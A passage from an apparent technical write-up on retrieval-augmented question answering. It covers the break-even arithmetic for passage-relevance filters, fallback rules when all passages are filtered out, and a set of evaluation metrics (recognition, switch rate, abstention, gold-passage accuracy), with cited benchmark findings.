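The filter gains 48 answers and loses 24. It would break even if it discarded 20% of the gold passages instead of 10%. With the discard rate at 10%, it would break even if only a quarter of the questions had unhelpful passages. Improving the search component lowers *s*, so a filter that helps today can become harmful after an upgrade.

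Real prompts usually contain several passages. Cuconasu and colleagues' results suggest that adding a hard distractor beside a gold passage lowers Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about 7 points. Losing the gold passage would lower it by about 36 points, from 80% to 44% closed-book. To raise accuracy overall, a filter would therefore have to remove more than five such distractors for every gold passage it discards. Yoran and colleagues' filter did discard some useful passages.

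With private documents, *m* is close to zero, so a filter can't recover correct answers and can only turn wrong answers into refusals. Suppose the model in the example answers wrongly from 60% of the unhelpful passages and otherwise declines. The filter then prevents 192 wrong answers and loses 54 correct ones. It is worth using if the harm of a wrong answer is more than 0.28 (54 ÷ 192) times the benefit of a correct one.

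The system also needs a rule for when the filter removes every passage. It can search again, decline to answer, or, if the user allows answers from memory, ask the model the question without passages. In that last case, it should use a plain closed-book prompt, because keeping a useless passage might produce the kind of refusal that Yeh and Li saw from instruction-tuned Gemma on questions it could answer.

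### What to measure

An evaluation should report four results for the same questions and passages.

| Result | How to measure it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Ask in a separate request whether each passage helps, for both gold and unhelpful passages | A judge that accepts or rejects nearly everything |
| Switch rate | Compare answers with and without the unhelpful passage, split by the model's judgement, and subtract the rate with neutral text | Steering that recognition didn't prevent |
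| Abstention | Count refusals separately for questions the system should answer and those it should decline | A system that always declines or never does |
| Accuracy with gold passages | Include facts that the model can't know from training | A system that ignores its passages |

Separate averages for recognition and answer switching don't show how often a model switches on the passages it recognises as irrelevant. On Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged 59% of *CUB*'s distracting passages irrelevant and changed its closed-book answer on 69% of all the distracting passages. Its switch rate on the passages it recognised could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 100%. For random statements, the average switch rate was informative only because the model recognised nearly all of them as irrelevant. Recording both results for each passage would give the exact rate without extra work.

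An evaluation that reports only how often models attempt answerable questions can make repeated searching look like an improvement, even when it reduces correct abstentions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 40 combinations of model and thinking setting. One round of retrieval raised the average share of answerable questions attempted from 90.6% to 97.3%, and the share of correct abstentions from 17.1% to 56.4%. Repeated searching raised attempts slightly further, to 97.9%, but lowered correct abstentions to 46.4%.

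Some responses decline to answer and then answer anyway. *MARO* (2026) gives these hedged responses their own category, whereas most benchmarks force them into one of two categories. In a system with several parts, the record should show which part declined. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) distinguishes between cases where the judging model abstained and cases where a validation rule overruled it, since both produce the same verdict.

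The unhelpful passages should include near misses. Chen, Hua and Xiao found that counting shared words separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. When the unanswerable questions were ones people wrote about the same passage, it succeeded only 57.3% of the time, close to chance. A filter that does well on random passages may therefore have learned little more than word matching.

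Automatic graders should be checked against people, because their own parametric knowledge can influence their grading. In Sun, Bai and Dredze's test, one context recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. GPT-4o, as the grader, marked an answer wrong for repeating this advice, although the task was to answer from the context. On 50 examples, Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people, and 0.90 between two people. Builders measuring a switch rate can avoid much of this problem by asking the grader only whether the model's answers mean the same thing.
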